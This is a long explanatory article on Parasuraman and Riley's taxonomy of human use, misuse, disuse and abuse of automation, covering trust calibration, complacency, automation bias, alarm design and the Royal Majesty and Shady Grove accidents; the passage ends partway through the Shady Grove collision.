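# Parasuraman and Riley on the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation

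## What are the four categories, and what decides whether people use automation?

Use, misuse, disuse and abuse are terms researchers apply to the ways people deal with automation. They come from *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review in the journal *Human Factors* by Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley of the Honeywell Technology Center. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how design helps or hinders them. The review covers evidence from aviation, manufacturing, ground transport and medicine.

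Parasuraman and Riley focused on the people who still have a job to do after automation is introduced. Most writing on automation at the time dealt with sensors, controls and software, and public discussion dealt with what the machines could do and how much money they might save. An autopilot relieves the pilot of steering, but the pilot then has to choose a mode, enter the settings, notice when something goes wrong and take over. This is a different job from flying by hand, and sometimes a harder one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly says in the automation chapter of its 2003 design standard that organisations often introduce automation to reduce workload, but that it can add to the workload instead, or distract or bore the people who run it.

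### The definitions

In the review, automation means a machine, usually a computer, carrying out a function that a person previously carried out. The FAA standard uses nearly the same wording. Automation comes in degrees, which researchers call levels of automation. A navigation system may only show a map. It may instead suggest a route and wait for the driver to accept it, or pick the route and let the driver object. In a self-driving car, the computer also follows the route.

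In 2000 Parasuraman and two colleagues also distinguished automation by the kind of work the machine takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, or doing it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a widely used review of research on trust, explain why the kind of work matters to the operator, who works with the automation and can step in. The operator can watch how well a machine gathers information without relying on it, but has to hand over control to a machine that acts, such as an automatic pump controller, before there is anything to watch.

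A delivery driver with a navigation system can illustrate use, misuse and disuse. *Use* means the operator voluntarily turns automation on or off, as when the driver turns the system on in an unfamiliar town and off again near the depot. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. For example, the driver stops reading road signs and follows the system into a street that closed last week. *Disuse* is neglecting or under-using automation that would have helped. After several false warnings about traffic jams, the driver mutes the system and later gets stuck for an hour in a jam.

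Parasuraman and Riley define *abuse* as designers automating functions, and managers introducing the automation, "without due regard for the consequences for human performance". Suppose the delivery firm locks every van to the computer's route and times each driver against it, without asking what the driver should do about a flooded road. The driver's job is then whatever the software doesn't do. Abuse also encourages misuse and disuse, since a driver in that position may stop thinking about the route or look for ways to defeat the system.

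In writing about AI, "misuse" usually means using a system to do harm, but in this literature it has nothing to do with bad intentions. People who misuse automation are often conscientious and busy.

Defining misuse as over-reliance and disuse as under-reliance leaves open how much reliance is right. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) give a test in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. A rational decision maker relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would give a better result. The test is awkward to apply because it requires knowing how good the aid is, how good the person is without it, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

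### What makes an operator switch automation on

In their 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley were most cautious about use, although it looks like the simple category. They considered attitudes to automation, mental workload, the effort of deciding whether to engage an aid, trust, self-confidence and risk. Some of these factors had decent experimental support by then, and others had little.

Two studies that the review cites found no relationship between the attitudes people expressed toward automation and how far they relied on it. Lee and See report a related result. Researchers sorted participants by their score on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. High scorers detected 53.4% of the failures and low scorers 18.7%, although one would expect more trusting people to monitor less carefully.

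The evidence on workload was mixed. Operators often say that they switch automation on because they are busy, but when experimenters made a laboratory task harder, use often stayed the same. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) suggests a reason. In its first experiment, a simulated warehouse job with an easier and a harder version, difficulty did not affect how much people used the aid. In the second, participants picked out hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. The third found that perceived difficulty influenced use. So workload probably does matter, provided that the operator notices the change. Participants may not notice a modest change that seems substantial to the experimenter.

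Deciding whether to use an aid and setting it up both take effort, which Parasuraman and Riley call cognitive overhead. This overhead can put people off an aid that would have helped them. Dzindolet and colleagues note that when switching is a nuisance, people stay in whatever mode they started in, which encourages misuse if they began with the automation on and disuse if they began by hand. Training seems to reduce the overhead. Patton describes a study in which people with seven hours of practice changed the level of automation more often than newcomers did, in part because switching took them less thought.

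Trust and self-confidence have the best support, and they influence automation use jointly. John Lee (the Lee of Lee and See) and Neville Moray ran the central experiments in the early 1990s. Participants operated a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch at any time. One subsystem failed occasionally under either kind of control. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to choose the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when their self-confidence was greater. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that participants also rarely switched between the two within a session, even after a failure.

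How confident people feel affects whether they use automation, but it may have little to do with how well they perform. Patton cites a study by Riley that found no correlation between how accurately people did a task by hand and how much they used the automation. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw the verdict of a computerised "contrast detector" only after giving each answer. At the end, they were offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials, and they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's. Among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own.

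Lack of trust was part of the explanation. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others thought it fairer for the reward to depend on their own work, a reason missing from the 1997 list. About one in six of those paired with the machine gave this kind of reason, compared with 44% of those who believed their aid was another person. The stakes in these laboratory experiments were small, and pilots or plant operators may feel differently about fairness, but they seem likely to share the sense that the job is theirs to do.

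Risk is on the list because it plausibly changes all the other factors, but there is less evidence for it. Parasuraman and Riley state that it can influence use. Dzindolet and colleagues make conflicting predictions about the direction of the effect. They argue that heavy penalties for failure make people put in more effort and therefore rely less on the aid, so disuse may be the larger problem in combat. Some soldiers interviewed after the Gulf War said they had turned their automated systems off. But they also predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. Those experiments never varied the stakes, so they cannot show which prediction is right.

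### Riley's model and the trouble with prediction

Riley had been working since the late 1980s on a model that combines these factors, and the 1997 review reproduces it as a diagram. Arrows run to reliance on automation from trust, self-confidence, workload, perceived risk, fatigue and other factors, and further arrows link these factors to one another. The diagram distinguishes links that had experimental support from links that were only hypotheses. It has no weights or equations, so it can't be used to calculate what a particular operator will choose.

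Much of the difficulty comes from how the factors affect one another. A busy operator has more to gain from switching on an aid but less attention to spare for setting it up, so a rise in workload can both encourage and discourage its use. The FAA standard describes something similar among experts, who cope with badly designed automation by using only some of its functions, especially when they are busy. Task difficulty can also affect use through self-confidence. In Patton's warehouse experiment, making the task harder didn't change people's confidence in themselves, which may be one reason it didn't change their use of the aid either.

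People also differ in how readily they use automation. Riley found that airline pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. The students had more confidence in themselves and preferred manual control even where it was plainly the worse strategy. Lee and See report that the usual explanation for this difference is pilots' familiarity with automation, but individuals within a group also differ a good deal. In the pasteurisation plant, some participants tended towards manual control throughout and others towards automation, although all faced the same plant and faults.

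Lee and See suggest how such differences could grow from very small ones. Trust depends largely on watching the automation work, and when a machine acts, operators can only watch it work by relying on it. Two operators might start with nearly the same level of trust, one just above the point at which they would switch the controller on and the other just below. The first switches it on, sees it perform well and trusts it more the next day. The second stays in manual control and learns nothing about the machine, so trust has no reason to rise and may fall. After a week they look like different types of people. If this account is right, a questionnaire given on the first morning would have had to be extremely precise to tell them apart, which would help explain why general attitudes have been poor predictors.

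For the same reason, when an aid starts out unreliable and then improves, people tend to trust it less than its later performance warrants. In experiments on process control, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant fault, since operators could learn to work around the constant one. Lee and See also looked for a level of reliability below which trust collapses. The estimates they found ranged from 90% down to 60%, depending on the system, so a designer cannot take any single figure as a safe minimum.

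### Trust, reliance and calibration

In the 1997 review, trust was one factor among several. Lee and See started from its categories of misuse and disuse and asked what trust would have to be like for people to avoid both. Other researchers had defined trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a kind of behaviour. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and has something to lose, and they classed reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot completely and still fly by hand because there is no time to set it up.

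Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and may lead to disuse. The match can also fail in resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, or in specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the automation (functional specificity) or to its state at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

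As an example with invented numbers, suppose the navigation system in the delivery van picks a good route between towns 95% of the time, but leads the driver to the right entrance on a new housing estate only 55% of the time. Four drivers say how often they expect it to be right.

| Driver | Expects on routes | Expects on entrances | How trust fits the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | Well calibrated on both tasks |
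| B | 75% | 75% | Low functional specificity: one figure for the whole system |
| C | 78% | 72% | Poor resolution: a gap of 40 points shrinks to 6 |
| D | 65% | 25% | Good resolution, but distrust on both tasks |

If the van needs routes and entrances equally often, the system is right 75% of the time overall, so driver B's trust is correct on average but 20 points too low for routes and 20 points too high for entrances. B is therefore prone to disuse on routes and misuse on entrances, and a survey asking how much B trusts "the navigation system" would not reveal either error. If a map update raises the figure for entrances from 55% to 90% and driver A still expects 55% a month later, A has low temporal specificity. A's trust used to be well calibrated, but it has become distrust because the system changed and A's expectation did not.

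The percentage here stands in for trust, which is an attitude rather than a probability. Some researchers do define trust as the reliability a person predicts for the system in a given situation. Dzindolet and colleagues object that people can't decide whether to use a system from its predicted reliability alone, because they need to compare it with a standard, usually their own ability. If the system is right 55% of the time, a driver who is new to the estate and finds the right entrance 40% of the time should follow it, but one who has delivered there for years and finds it 90% of the time should not. Both drivers could have perfectly calibrated trust in the system, but to choose well they also need a fair idea of their own skill, which people tend to overestimate.

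Designers should not simply aim for more trust. The FAA standard's passage on increasing users' trust also states that higher trust is not always better, because people may then overlook errors. Well-calibrated trust helps against misuse and disuse but does not rule them out, because trust, as Lee and See write, "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". Workload, self-confidence, effort and time pressure also affect whether people rely on automation.

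Later evidence supports the caution, perhaps more strongly than they expected. Patton collected published correlations between how much people said they trusted an automated system and how much they relied on it. The average was about 0.15 (the dissertation's discussion gives 0.13), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from –0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from an experiment with six participants. In the journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), Patton and Wickens conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

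These weak correlations don't contradict the pasteurisation experiments, where an equation describing how trust and reliance change over time accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. The correlations show whether more trusting people rely more on automation than less trusting people do. The equation describes changes in the same people over time, and it can use their past reliance, since an operator who relied on the controller a moment ago will probably go on doing so. Each operator's reliance could rise and fall with that operator's own trust while a comparison between operators showed almost nothing, because one person may give a 7 out of 10 to a level of trust that another rates as a 4. Anyone who wants to predict behaviour from a trust questionnaire should expect the weak relationship found in the comparisons between people.

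Patton suggests that where people look may reveal their trust in automation better than what they switch on. The average correlation between trust and time spent watching the automation was –0.31, so people who trusted it more tended to check it less. The evidence is thin, because this figure rests on two experiments, with 35 and six participants, and weakens to –0.14 when a third is included. But the idea fits Patton's argument about operators who have no real choice. Someone who distrusts a system but must depend on it is likely to keep checking it, which takes attention away from their other tasks. A record of when the automation was on would not distinguish that operator from one who was content to use it.

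## Why do people rely on automation too much?

Parasuraman and Riley divided the effects of misuse into failures of monitoring and biased decisions. A well-known monitoring failure led to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995. About an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the antenna cable of its satellite navigation receiver came loose. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without allowing for wind or current, and only a small code on its display showed the change. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 30 hours. The officers on watch kept plotting the position from the same receiver and didn't compare it with the independent radio navigation system on the bridge. The ship was about 17 miles off course when it struck shoals near Nantucket. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the officers'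 over-reliance on the automation among the probable causes.

### Failures of monitoring

People in aviation called this complacency before anyone had measured it. Dzindolet and colleagues quote a 1981 definition by the human factors researcher Earl Wiener, "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Nobody can observe suspicion directly, so experimenters counted the malfunctions that people missed. Measured this way, automation complacency is poorer detection of malfunctions when a task is automated than when a person does it by hand.

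The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a PC-based flight simulation. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to watch for any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine caught 88% of malfunctions throughout for some participants and 56% throughout for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

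Participants caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group included people whose automation missed 44% of all malfunctions and people whose automation missed few, so consistent automation seems to make people less watchful even when it is consistently poor. In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants caught nearly all the failures whether reliability varied or not, so boredom alone can't explain the result. People stopped checking the automated task when other tasks needed their attention.

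On these averages, fewer malfunctions got past both the automation and the participants when the automation was less reliable, although the participants had more to do. If the 33% detection rate held for the routine that caught 88% of malfunctions, participants missed two thirds of the remaining 12%, so about 8% of all malfunctions went undetected. The alternating routine caught only about 72% on average, but participants caught 82% of the rest, leaving about 5% undetected.

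Designers are unlikely to make an aid erratic on purpose, but they can turn it off for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants do the automated task manually for ten minutes partway through. One group took over the task at a fixed time, while in another group only those who had been monitoring badly took it over. Both groups detected more automation failures afterwards.

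The automation in the 1993 experiment failed more often than real equipment usually does, so Robert Molloy and Parasuraman ran a version in 1996 in which it failed only once in a session. People who had manual tasks to do at the same time were again worse at noticing the failure, and they were more likely to miss it if it came late in the session.

Most of these participants had no flying experience, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found complacency in experts as well as novices when they reviewed the experiments to that date in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Pilots showed it in the same kind of simulation, and experienced air traffic controllers showed it with an aid that predicted when aircraft would come too close together. When the aid failed to predict a conflict, the controllers were less likely to spot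 it than when they had no aid, and those who missed it had looked at the radar display less.

### Biased decisions

In a monitoring task, people have to notice that a machine has failed. Many aids instead give advice, and the person has to decide whether to take it. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for people's use of a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement", or mental short cut, for seeking and weighing evidence themselves. The short cut usually works, because the aid is usually right, but it can produce two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow an automated recommendation that is wrong.

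Mosier and Skitka proposed three causes of overreliance. People save effort by adopting the machine's answer. They credit the machine with authority, as they would an expert. They also feel less responsible for a task that they share with it, as members of a group often do. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in threes to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. An automated aid may have a similar effect if people treat it as another member of the team.

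In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested whether people would have missed the same events without an automated aid by giving one to half of 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and told students how to respond. The experimenters told students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

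The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed 41% of those six on average, compared with about 3% for those without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and participants followed it about four times out of six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 to the other group's 84. Aided participants gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 the aid got wrong. A designer who looked only at total scores would count the aid a success and miss that loss. Participants could have avoided it, and kept most of the gain, by also glancing at the gauges.

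Participants who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who believed it made them more accurate also made more errors. This fits the ideas about responsibility and authority, but participants answered the questions after the flights, so those who had relied heavily on the aid may just have been describing what they did.

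The camouflaged-soldier experiments provide evidence for the effort-saving explanation. As the previous section described, students who saw the computer's answer only after giving their own tended to disuse it. In another experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues showed the computer's answer first. Participants made errors on 27% of the pictures that the computer got wrong and 13% of those it got right. They were no more careful with a detector that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 90% of the time. Seeing the computer's answer first may spare people the work of forming their own. The comparison is indirect, though, because the first experiment measured a single choice about payment and the second measured errors on each picture.

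Pilots made the same kinds of error as students. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights in a cockpit with electronic displays. When a false message warned of an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal, every pilot shut the engine down. Pilots also tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that pilots in this research had been told of five other indications of a fire, and that virtually all still shut down the engine.

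The pilots may have shut down the engine partly out of caution and partly out of deference to the computer. An airliner can fly on its remaining engine, and an ignored fire may be fatal. Skitka asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. The students were told how reliable each source was, and they showed no overall preference for the computer. Instead, they showed a general preference for action, tending to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, especially when a real fault would have released radiation. Pilots might therefore have reacted similarly to a fire light that no computer controlled.

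### Attention as the common cause

People who follow a computer's bad advice might look at the gauges and decide to believe the computer, or they might never look. When Skitka's imaginary scenarios gave students both sources, the bias towards the computer disappeared. This suggests, though not conclusively, that the simulator participants had not looked at the gauges. Reading about a reactor is very different from running one.

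Later experiments recorded what people checked. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. The readings needed to confirm a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, so the computer could log every check. In two earlier studies with this type of task, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, though some had.

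Manzey and colleagues concluded from their experiments that people make commission errors, in which they follow an automated aid's wrong advice, in three ways. Some don't fully check the advice. Others check it and see that other information contradicts it, but discount the contradiction. Still others open the right reading but don't take it in, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing.

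Parasuraman and Manzey's review explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention, though researchers had mostly studied them separately. An operator who neglects an automated gauge and one who accepts a diagnosis unchecked have both moved their attention elsewhere. How much they do this depends on the person, the situation and the automation. Each time an operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer. A failure makes it seem less safe, and Manzey and colleagues found that failures changed behaviour more than a run of good performance did. This also helps explain the 1993 result, since an aid that repeatedly becomes less reliable gives operators regular reasons to check it.

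The amount of work an aid takes over may matter too, but the findings conflict. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment with pilots facing ice on the wings or tail. One aid only identified the problem, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, and the aid that recommended an action did more harm. But in Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, automation bias was about the same whether the aid only diagnosed a fault, recommended a repair or carried it out.

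If the problem is where people put their attention, telling them to be careful may do little. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A journal experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, described in full in Skitka's NASA report, supports most of this. In it, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together. The experimenters told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the order to check, the prompt nor the second person reduced errors of either kind.

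Participants who had been taught about omission and commission errors by name followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, a third fewer than the 3.8 followed after ordinary training. So "cannot be prevented" is right only in the sense that training does not eliminate the problem. The same training had no effect on omission errors. A person who knows about commission errors can check each instruction as it appears, but when the aid gives no instruction, nothing prompts a check.

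The evidence on accountability is also mixed. In an experiment that Skitka and two colleagues published in 2000, students who expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors. Telling the airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. When Mosier and colleagues analysed the pilots' results afterwards, they found that those who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. But this may be because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case a manager couldn't produce the same behaviour by announcing a review.

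Trust explains less of this over-reliance than one might expect. In the studies in the previous section, higher trust ratings were only weakly linked to missing more failures, and were sometimes linked to missing fewer. Skitka's participants thought on average that their aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. People can evidently rely on an aid too much without overestimating its accuracy, perhaps because they are busy and its answer is already there.

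### Is complacency a "folk model"?

Some critics doubted that complacency explained anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a folk model, a familiar idea that passes for a scientific one. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into parts that researchers can measure. They also argued that nobody can prove such models wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

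The *Royal Majesty* shows why this worried them. An investigator might say that the officers missed the failed antenna because they were complacent, but the only evidence of their complacency would be that they missed it. Calling them complacent blames them without explaining the error, and it may end the inquiry before anyone asks why the warning was so small or why the bridge had no alarm comparing the two navigation systems.

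Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them) as constructs. They argued that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, and can distinguish it from the performance it is supposed to explain.

For complacency, the reply works better in the laboratory than in accident reports. The controllers' eye movements and the clicks in the life-support simulation are records of checking, separate from the errors that followed. These records could have shown that people who missed failures checked as much as everyone else, but mostly they didn't. Accident investigators rarely have such a record. The criticism still applies in part to the experiments, because a participant who opens the right reading without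 taking it in has checked, by any outward measure. If researchers count that as a lapse of attention too, they need evidence of it other than the error, or the reasoning is circular again.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, have since objected more broadly to treating people as components of work systems, a view they trace to a mechanical analogy going back to Newton and the eighteenth-century philosopher Julien Offray de La Mettrie. On this view, a complacent operator looks like a faulty part. Their objection doesn't cast doubt on the experimental results, which show that attention shifts in predictable ways when the work changes. It applies better to the term "complacency", which describes a character flaw, whereas the experiments mostly changed the task.

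### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray, who ran the pasteurisation plant experiments with Lee, raised a different objection, partly in work with Toshiyuki Inagaki. A person with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and should look least often at whatever is least likely to need it. It may therefore be right to check a very reliable machine only occasionally. Even someone who follows the best possible policy will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and find that they looked less often. Moray called looking too often scepticism, and considered it an error too.

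Skitka's experiment shows how much difference this makes. A gauge in the red zone went back to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. If we roughly assume that every event lasted that long, the 100 events took up 1,000 of the eight flights' 4,000 seconds. A participant without the aid who looked at a random moment therefore had about a 25% chance of finding something to do. With the aid, only the six unannounced events required an unprompted look, and the chance fell to 1.5%. Looking was then worthwhile only if missing an event was at least 67 times as bad as the distraction of a look. The experimenters told participants to be accurate but didn't specify how bad it was to miss an event or let the target drift, so we can't tell from these results whether missing 41% of the unannounced events was careless or sensible.

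The commission errors are harder to defend in this way. About one in 16 of the aid's instructions was wrong. Participants could have caught each error with a single glance, because the instruction indicated when to look and at which gauge, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions.

The life-support simulation comes closer to what Moray asked for. Confirming most diagnoses in it takes two to four specific readings, so researchers can compare the checks a participant made with those the diagnosis required. By that standard, most participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked too little. But the standard does not account for the time and effort that checking takes. An operator who has other alarms to deal with, and whose aid has been right a hundred times, might reasonably stop at one reading.

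## Why do people ignore useful automation, and when is the designer at fault?

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. A driver who mutes a navigation system after several false traffic warnings is reacting to a designer's decision about when the system should warn. Designers have to balance false alarms against missed dangers, and Parasuraman and Riley faulted them for often doing so without considering how rare the danger is.

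### How a good alarm can usually be wrong

An alarm's hit rate is the share of real dangers that set it off, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe situations that do. Most alarms compare a measurement with a threshold. For example, a car's collision warning might sound when the estimated time to impact drops below three seconds. If the designer raises the threshold to five seconds, the warning will catch more real dangers, but it will also sound for more drivers who were going to brake anyway. With the same sensor, the designer can only reduce misses by accepting more false alarms.

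A driver who hears the warning wants to know how likely it is to be true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call this the positive predictive value. It depends on the two rates and also on the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs at all. If the base rate is b, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, true alarms make up b × H of all situations and false alarms make up (1 − b) × F. Bayes' rule then gives:

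chance that an alarm is true = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

In this invented example, one situation in 1,000 is dangerous. The table compares the results of two thresholds in 100,000 situations, 100 of them dangerous.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 99% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Dangers caught | 99 | 90 |
| Dangers missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 999 |
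| Alarms that are true | about 1 in 51 | about 1 in 12 |

The strict threshold makes each alarm about four times as likely to be true but misses ten times as many dangers. Even then, eleven alarms in twelve are false. For half of the alarms to be true at a hit rate of 99%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly the base rate. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argued in *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centered collision-warning systems* that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with few false alarms per safe situation will give mostly false warnings.

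With the loose threshold, however, the alarm is wrong in only about one of every 95,000 situations in which it stays silent. People therefore have good reason to relax while it is quiet and to doubt it when it sounds, so the same device can encourage both misuse and disuse.

### What people do with unreliable alarms

Manzey and colleagues describe two experiments from 1995 that tested how people respond as alarms become less believable. David Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. James Bliss and colleagues tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering about three quarters of the alarms when three quarters were true. About one in ten answered all of the alarms or none.

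Matching is inefficient, though it seems reasonable. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random three quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time, because they ignore some true alarms and still answer some false ones.

In most workplaces, ignoring a real danger and responding to a false alarm are not equally bad. If an alarm is true once in 51 times, answering it is worthwhile if ignoring a real danger is more than 51 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Under Dzindolet and colleagues' proposed test, ignoring the alarm counts as disuse only if answering it is worthwhile. A driver who ignores a warning of a possible scratch in a car park may be behaving sensibly.

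Designers usually prefer a loose threshold because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. In the illustration, the loose threshold catches nine more dangers but produces 3,996 more false alarms, or 444 for each extra danger. That may be worthwhile for a fire or a crash, but only if people keep answering the alarms. If the extra false alarms reduce the share of true alarms that people answer by more than about 9%, the loose threshold averts fewer dangers than the strict one.

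People ignore fewer alarms when they can check whether the alarms are true. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, in which between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. When participants could not check and at most half of the alarms were true, most of them ignored a significant number. They ignored far fewer when they could look at the underlying data. This held even when checking took more effort, but adding another task changed how people responded. Being able to check alarms may therefore help less in a busy control room than in a laboratory.

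Some evidence also favours false alarms over misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft. An alert warned them of aircraft on a conflicting course, and it misjudged a quarter of the 80 aircraft in each condition. It made ten misses and ten false alarms in the first experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in the second. Pilots complied less readily with the second version, but they identified conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task. A likely reason is that they didn't need to watch the traffic display while the alert was silent. However, more than half of the aircraft were in conflict, so 72% of the alerts were true even in the version with more false alarms. The result offers little support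 for a system whose alarms are true only once in 51 times.

Parasuraman and Riley suggested that people might have more trust in "likelihood alarms", which grade the danger instead of only sounding or staying silent. Wickens and Colcombe tested this with an amber warning for uncertain cases and a red one for clearer conflicts. The extra level brought no overall benefit. In their first experiment, pilots responded faster with it when the cursor they had to control was easy to handle, but slower when it was hard. By contrast, in a 1988 experiment by Robert Sorkin and colleagues, graded alarms helped people respond to the alerted task when their other task was difficult. In another study, graded alarms made people more accurate at a visual search, but the search was their only task.

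How the alerts were graded may explain the disappointing result. In the first experiment, 81% of the red alerts were true, compared with 78% of the alerts in the two-level version. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. Moving the doubtful cases into their own category had hardly made the red alerts more likely to be true, and about half of the amber ones were false. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about a graded alarm whose top level is nearly always right.

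### When the fault lies with designers and managers

Designers choose a warning's threshold long in advance, and the operator is bound by that choice. Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, can force an aircraft down near the ground. On the DC-9 airliner, the wind-shear warning stays off for seven seconds while the flaps move, presumably to prevent false warnings. On 2 July 1994, a DC-9 met severe wind shear at 275 feet while the warning was off, and crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, cites the case as a reminder that designers cannot foresee everything.

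Parasuraman and Riley argued that automation moves some human error from the operator to the designer rather than removing it. The online summary *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* (2026) describes one of their examples, a sensor that detects an aircraft's weight on its wheels. Some controls that would be dangerous in the air, such as reverse thrust, stay locked until the sensor registers a landing. This protects against a pilot who uses them too early, but if the sensor fails, the controls stay locked when the pilot needs them on the runway.

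This kind of mistake becomes abuse when designers and managers automate whatever is technically convenient or saves money and leave the operator with the rest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed this in 1983, as Hollnagel and Dekker recall. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support. Managers usually install automation because it does the job more reliably than a person, but then ask a person to check that it is working.

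Parasuraman and Riley also argued that automation can stand in for a manager. Subordinates may question or disobey a manager's order to work in a certain way. If the machine permits only that way of working, the manager's decision takes effect with no one present for them to argue with. Their example was a collision on the Washington Metrorail.

### The collision at Shady Grove

On the snowy night of 6 January 1996, a Metrorail train slid past the platform at Shady Grove, the last station on its line, and hit an empty train standing on the same track. The train operator died, and the two passengers were unhurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the events in *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996).

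A computer controlled the train's acceleration, speed and braking, while the operator monitored it. Staff in a central control room could lower a train's top speed, but the train could receive the new limit only at a station. For most of Metrorail's 20 years, controllers had let operators drive by hand in bad weather. Operators also drove by hand one day a week for practice, and on the first trip each morning in case something had gone wrong on the track overnight.

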